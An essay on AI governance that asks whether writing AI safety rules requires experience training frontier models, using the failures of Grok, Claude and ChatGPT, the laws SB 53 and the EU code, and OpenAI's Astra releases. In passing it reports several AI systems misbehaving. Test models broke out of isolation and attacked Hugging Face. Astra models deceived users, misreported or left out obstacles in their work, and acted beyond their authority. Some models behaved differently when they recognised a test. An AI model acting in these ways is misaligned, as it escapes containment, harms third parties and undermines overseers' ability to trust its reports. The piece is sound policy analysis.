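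Judging these guesses by xAI's explanation assumes that it is correct, which nobody outside the company has confirmed. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Johnston may have overstated this, since Grok could have had more than one fault, but the unprompted Nazi references that Engadget reported fit xAI's account poorly. If training had left Grok unusually vulnerable to those three lines, Goedecke and Messing were partly right.

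### What published prompts gave outsiders

xAI began to publish Grok's prompts after the May failure, and OpenAI published Codex's prompt along with the program's source code. Outsiders could therefore read the instructions but not the training records. This is a partial natural experiment in access, though a rough one, because the companies chose what to publish and the faults differed.

In April 2026, readers of the Codex files found an instruction, printed twice, never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reasoned that because companies usually keep such prompts as short as possible, the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reproduces his post, dated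 a day before OpenAI's explanation. He was right about the habit, but nothing in the prompt could have led him to the training reward that caused it.

The Grok prompt was a less reliable guide because it was incomplete. If readers had seen the retired lines as well as the "politically incorrect" one, they would have had better candidates for the cause. When Grok 4 began looking up Musk's opinions, xAI published its prompt patch, and Willison (2025) identified the most relevant new line within a day. That line showed how xAI was suppressing the behavior, but not how Grok 4 had acquired it.

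Source code and detailed logs helped more. The developer johnzfitch found a fault in Codex that OpenAI's own engineers had missed in a week of searching. Reddit users who had turned on detailed logging found that Claude Code was handing tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's postmortem does not address this, and another user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the company said it had withdrawn them.

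### Records and skill

The table sets out what the companies needed for their main explanations, judging from their published accounts.

| Fault | Records | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's South Africa replies, 2025 | The live prompt and its history of edits | Very little |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, 2025 | The full prompt, the failed threads and the same model | Careful testing |
| Claude's server faults, 2025 | Server logs, source code and the chips | Running large models on specialised hardware |
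| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | Past versions of the code and prompt, and users' reports | Debugging and evaluation |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | The list of training changes and reward signals | Some experience of training |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–2026 | Reward scores and answers from training | Some experience of training |

Outsiders lacked the records for every case in the table, but only the last two cases required experience in training models. Much of the work in those two was still ordinary analysis. Once OpenAI had compared answers that mentioned goblins with answers that didn't, one reward signal "stood out immediately". Knowledge of training helped the researchers to suspect the personality training and to check whether the habit had spread beyond it. A university researcher who had trained small models could probably have thought to do both.

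Published explanations may make diagnosis look easier than it was, since they tend to leave out the false leads. An insider's experience may have saved weeks by ruling these out early. To measure this advantage, a company could give an outside team the complete records of an old, unpublished failure and compare how long the team and its own staff took to find the cause. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026 might allow such a trial.

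Insiders sometimes lack records too, as Anthropic's engineers did in 2025 because of the company's privacy rules. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic wrote that the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

### How often safety research has needed a frontier model

Access also matters in research. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety work requires frontier systems. In 2026 a researcher tested that argument on 521 AI safety papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025 and drawn from three reviews of the field. The researcher used a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, to assess how far each work's central result had depended on frontier models, and obtained a verdict for 477 of them. "Most cited" here means the top quarter by citations per year.

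| Role of frontier models | All 477 works | 96 most cited works |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, because theory or weaker models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Helpful, but weaker models also showed the main result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The 2.7% amounts to 13 works, seven of which are among the most cited. Need also varied by subject and was highest, at 8.9%, in research on controlling and monitoring models that might misbehave. In interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, theory or weaker models were enough for 86.5% of the work. This fits poorly with Anthropic's argument that research on a model's inner workings is among the kinds that require systems built in-house.

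A language model did the classification, so it is open to doubt. The researcher checked ten works by hand and agreed with the model on five. The other five ratings differed by one level, and none involved the "necessary" category. But at a rate of 2.7%, a sample of ten would usually contain no "necessary" works, so the check hardly tested that category. A better test used a random sample of 100 works in which the model had found no "necessary" ones. The model found five when the researcher reworded the instructions to favour frontier dependence. The rarity of such work therefore seems fairly secure, but the split between "helpful" and "not needed" is less so.

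The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, which may depend most on frontier models. Many of the weaker models that were good enough had been frontier models a year or two earlier, so research that used them still depended on earlier frontier development.

Needing a frontier model is also different from needing to have trained one, since outsiders can rent many such models. The figures therefore don't show how much of the research required a developer's own experience. They are even weaker evidence about rule-writing, because a researcher can often demonstrate a danger on an older model, while someone deciding whether a new model is safe to release needs evidence about that model.

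## Which safety rules depend on training knowledge

After most of the failures, the company responsible promised to change its practices. A regulator could turn each promise, such as "no prompt edit goes live without review", into a safety rule binding on every developer. Sorting the promises by the knowledge needed to write them gives a rough idea of how much of a rulebook requires the expertise of people who have trained frontier models.

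### The remedies, sorted

| Remedy | Who adopted or promised it | Knowledge needed to write it as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every prompt edit | xAI, 2025; Anthropic, 2026 | Software operations |
| Published prompts | xAI, 2025 | Software operations |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | xAI, 2025 | Software operations |
| Continuous quality tests on the live service | Anthropic, 2025 | Software operations |
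| Soak periods and gradual rollouts | Anthropic, 2026 | Software operations |
| More staff use the same version as customers | Anthropic, 2026 | Software operations |
| Trials with volunteers, and notes on known limitations even for small updates | OpenAI, 2025 | Software operations |
| No live internet in internal tests or training | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Network security |
| Tests on each model for every prompt change, with ablations | Anthropic, 2026 | Software testing, plus familiarity with the model to choose the tests |
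| Tests for flattery before release | OpenAI, 2025 | How people use the product, and some knowledge of what rewards teach |
| Removal of a reward that teaches a bad habit | OpenAI, 2026 | Training experience |
| Repair of flawed practice tasks | Anthropic, 2026 | Training experience |
| A written safety argument before a large training run continues | OpenAI, 2026 | Training experience |
| Power to block a release over a model's behaviour | OpenAI, 2025 | Technical knowledge and a judgement about acceptable risk |

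An engineer at a bank or an airline could have drafted the first eight remedies. The count is only a rough guide, because companies tend to announce the remedies that are easiest to explain. One bad reward signal can also matter more than several lax procedures.

The main difficulty with these eight rules was enforcing them, not knowing what to write. xAI had already promised round-the-clock monitoring when Grok praised Hitler, yet it was slow to switch @grok off, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the promise. A regulator with the power to enforce such a promise would not need to know how Grok was trained.

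People can also require work that they could not do themselves. Legislators require companies to have their accounts audited, though few legislators could do the audit. Someone who has never trained a model could write a rule requiring developers to test each prompt change on every model that will receive it. Litvak's email experiment, in which the same wording suited one model and not another, is enough to justify such a rule. Choosing good tests for a particular model takes more familiarity with that model, but the rule can leave the choice to the developer and require the developer to publish the results.

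Reward signals are harder to audit because the auditor has to know which traits to suspect. With access to the scores, she could use ordinary statistics to repeat OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without goblins, but nobody would have thought to check for goblins in advance, including people who have watched many rewards go wrong. Those people should still be able to list more traits to check than other auditors could.

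### Sixteen legislators and a chatbot

Outsiders have already tried asking a developer about its procedures. Fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, put five questions to Elon Musk in a U.S. Senate (2025) letter dated 21 July, two weeks after Grok praised Hitler. They asked:

1. what xAI does to keep its models from promoting hate speech, including any limits on its training data;
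2. which safety tests it completes before it updates Grok;
3. whether it followed a different process for the update of 14 May, and which checks on prompt edits it had introduced since;
4. whether it followed a different process for the update of 4 July;
5. whether either round of testing showed signs of antisemitism, and if so, why xAI released the update.

These questions are precise, nobody needed training knowledge to write them, and honest answers would have been useful. A yes to the last question would mean xAI saw the danger and went ahead, which is a failure of release discipline. A no would mean it had either not tested for the danger or missed it in testing, and the answer to the second question would help show which.

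Nine days before the letter, xAI had blamed a code change of 7 July that put retired instructions into the prompt, but the legislators asked about 4 July. They asked twice about training data and never about the text the software had given the model, so xAI could have answered all five questions accurately without mentioning the code change. A web programmer who had read xAI's statement would have noticed this as easily as someone who had trained Grok.

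### Rules for companies and rules for models

The July update also poses a problem for any law that regulates models, because the update didn't change the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the company instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI.

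They think AI developers are, in one respect, more like banks than drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, but a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI safety, too, is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model. They were writing about severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but their argument fits configuration failures very well.

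Their approach also requires less of officials because, they argue, generalist legislators can follow changes in company spending more easily than changes in how models work. And a company doesn't need to decide whether an altered model counts as a new one if its duties don't depend on the answer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure proposal would probably have missed the July update, though. They think it makes little sense to require a significant disclosure for every small change to a model's weights, the software around it or the way customers reach it. Instead, a developer would report at regular intervals and whenever it made a major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Nobody at xAI seems to have thought the code change was a major decision. To catch it, a law would need to cover small changes, for example by requiring a company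 to compare the full text reaching the model before and after each release. A law aimed at companies could include that requirement, and a competent software engineer could draft it.

The $1 billion spending threshold also leaves a gap. A small firm that builds a product on another company's frontier model writes its own system prompt, and a bad line in that prompt can do harm even though the firm spends far less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread beyond the largest developers, and say they have no very good answer for the rest.

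### What California and the EU require after release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). As enacted, it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act does not define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts.

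A new system prompt, search tool or sampling routine doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer probably wouldn't have to treat any of them as a substantial modification. SB 53 could still cover these changes indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Each company decides whether its framework promises a review of every prompt edit, but if it does, California could penalise the company for skipping a review.

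The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers more of the settings. Signatories must include the system prompt in the report they give regulators on each of their riskiest models. They must update the report when something materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The code's examples include access to new tools, more computing power for each answer and changes in how products use the model. Giving a model live search could therefore require an update. A routine prompt edit or a server fault would require one only if it weakened the argument about severe risks.

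Neither text would have caught most of the failures, mainly because they were not severe enough. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how its practices fit both texts. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. By any published account, Grok's posts, Claude's stray Thai characters and ChatGPT's flattery fell far below that threshold.

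Older laws may cover more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when models under test broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. A court doesn't need to explain why the models broke out to decide whether a company took reasonable care to contain a test, although expert witnesses will presumably argue about what the company should have expected.

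### The shortage of expertise in government

Even simple rules need people to enforce them, and governments have few who could. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that the knowledge needed to govern frontier AI sits almost entirely inside the companies that governments would regulate. Regulators have smaller budgets, struggle to match private salaries and cannot see much of the information that companies treat as confidential. A company can then flood officials with technical detail, or show them only the evidence that suits it, and the officials cannot check it independently. Von Knebel calls this information capture.

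Each way of borrowing expertise has drawbacks. Secondments, in which specialists spend time in government, can build skill, and some studies find that industry prefers to hire regulators who were tougher than average. But commissioners who later join industry tend to become more favourable to it in their last year in office. Advisory panels are cheap and quick to set up. But an EU expert group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and it dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

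The shortage is most serious for the last few remedies in the table. A regulator can hire an ordinary software auditor to check whether a company reviews its prompt edits. To check what a reward signal taught a model, it needs either experience training models or outside specialists with very good access. OpenAI is now trying the second option, and on 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations, none of them a frontier developer. Depending on the task, they may get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's post-training alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

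Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. They will first examine the claim that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This is as close as any outsider has publicly come to auditing rewards. If Apollo finds something that OpenAI's researchers missed, experience training a frontier model will look less essential for this work than the table implies.

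thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction affects the knowledge in dispute because insiders share much of what they know in conversation.

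### Tests of the wrong thing

Defenders of the insider claim can fairly reply that an outsider can easily write "test the model before release", but a test can measure the wrong thing. A company that passes such a test will then have official proof of safety that means very little.

California came close to making such a mistake. SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, on the assumption that training computation largely determines what a model can do. That month OpenAI released o1, which improved by reasoning longer before it answered. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have escaped the bill. OpenAI's staff knew about o1 before legislators did, but they could have explained this fact about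 an unreleased product in one confidential meeting. The example supports consulting developers more than it supports letting them write the rules.

Behaviour tests can also mislead regulators. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes models that recognise when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the tester wants. OpenAI found that models which often reason this way respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A regulator who relied on the test scores alone would have thought those models more dangerous than they were, and could make the opposite mistake with other models. The tests still had some value, because models that scored better also tended to behave better in real use.

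Such tests also go out of date. OpenAI writes that an environment realistic enough to fool one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A statute that named a particular test would therefore become outdated, even if an expert wrote it. A better rule would require the developer to show, for each new model, that its test results still match what happens in live use. Writing this rule takes no training knowledge, though judging the developer's evidence may take a lot.

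Training experience also does not guarantee a good test, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o and Anthropic found with Claude Code's word limit. Both companies had people who understood these models as well as anyone. A statistician with no experience of training could have objected to OpenAI's reliance on thumbs-up clicks by asking what the model had learned to maximise.

### Where to put the threshold

Deciding what score should block a release involves two kinds of question. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 test tasks and it never exceeds its authority. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of unauthorised actions is below 0.3%, provided the test tasks resemble real ones. If customers set the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 unauthorised actions daily. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence,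 the developer would need about 300,000 test tasks with no unauthorised actions.

People who have trained the model may be best placed to judge whether the test tasks resemble real ones and whether the model could distinguish the two. They have no special insight into how many unauthorised actions the public should tolerate. That depends on how bad the actions are, whom they harm and what people gain from the product, and the people harmed have at least as good a claim to be heard as the engineers.

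Nothing learned by training a model could settle how much harm should count as catastrophic, and OpenAI's own policies set very different thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its internal safety policy, reserves "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to match the law, starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion and acknowledges that the two policies may define catastrophic risk differently. The same company, with the same technical knowledge, thus uses two thresholds that differ at least 40-fold in casualties and 200-fold in money.

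### Whether knowing the danger leads to restraint

Anthropic's case for building frontier models assumes that people who understand the dangers will act on what they know. In April 2025, OpenAI overruled testers who felt its new version of GPT-4o was slightly off. In September 2026, it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before its annual developer conference.

OpenAI had planned to release Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives two reasons from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a syndicated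 Wall Street Journal report, calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

Part of the decision drew on knowledge of training. Jain told CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up at an obstacle. Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and the same persistence may have made it overstep its authority. An outsider who saw only the improved laziness score might have welcomed it.

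OpenAI seems to have had able staff in both years, so expertise alone does not explain why it decided differently. In 2025 the formal tests looked good and only the testers' impressions were bad, whereas Astra failed the formal tests. After GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and the Astra case suggests that it kept that promise. But because Astra failed the formal tests, the case does not show whether OpenAI would now keep its other promise, to listen to testers' concerns even when the formal tests look good.

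The company was also under much more pressure in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face had made headlines and Altman had endorsed a call for the industry to slow down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite a safety framework that it admitted was outdated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the stricter system. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Developers of new models must produce stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which OpenAI says slows its releases. These are serious steps, but most followed an accident that had harmed another company.

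Experience in other industries gives little reason to expect expertise to lead to restraint. Von Knebel cites Boeing, which won the right to certify much of its own work and then missed critical faults in the 737 MAX, even though its engineers knew more about the aircraft than any official did. OpenAI's 2025 framework also let competition influence its requirements. The Decoder reported that the company could adjust them if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not rise.

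Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it. Some users had threatened to switch to Anthropic's models as soon as they heard of the delay, and rivals further behind have even stronger reasons to hurry. Jackson also cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. In simulations, the model attacked targets without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute found this by testing, although it has never trained a frontier model.

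Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar fault had helped stop the release of GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had refused in September. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has not published the score that a model must reach. A law could require developers to state that score before they run the tests, and writing it would not take any experience of training models.
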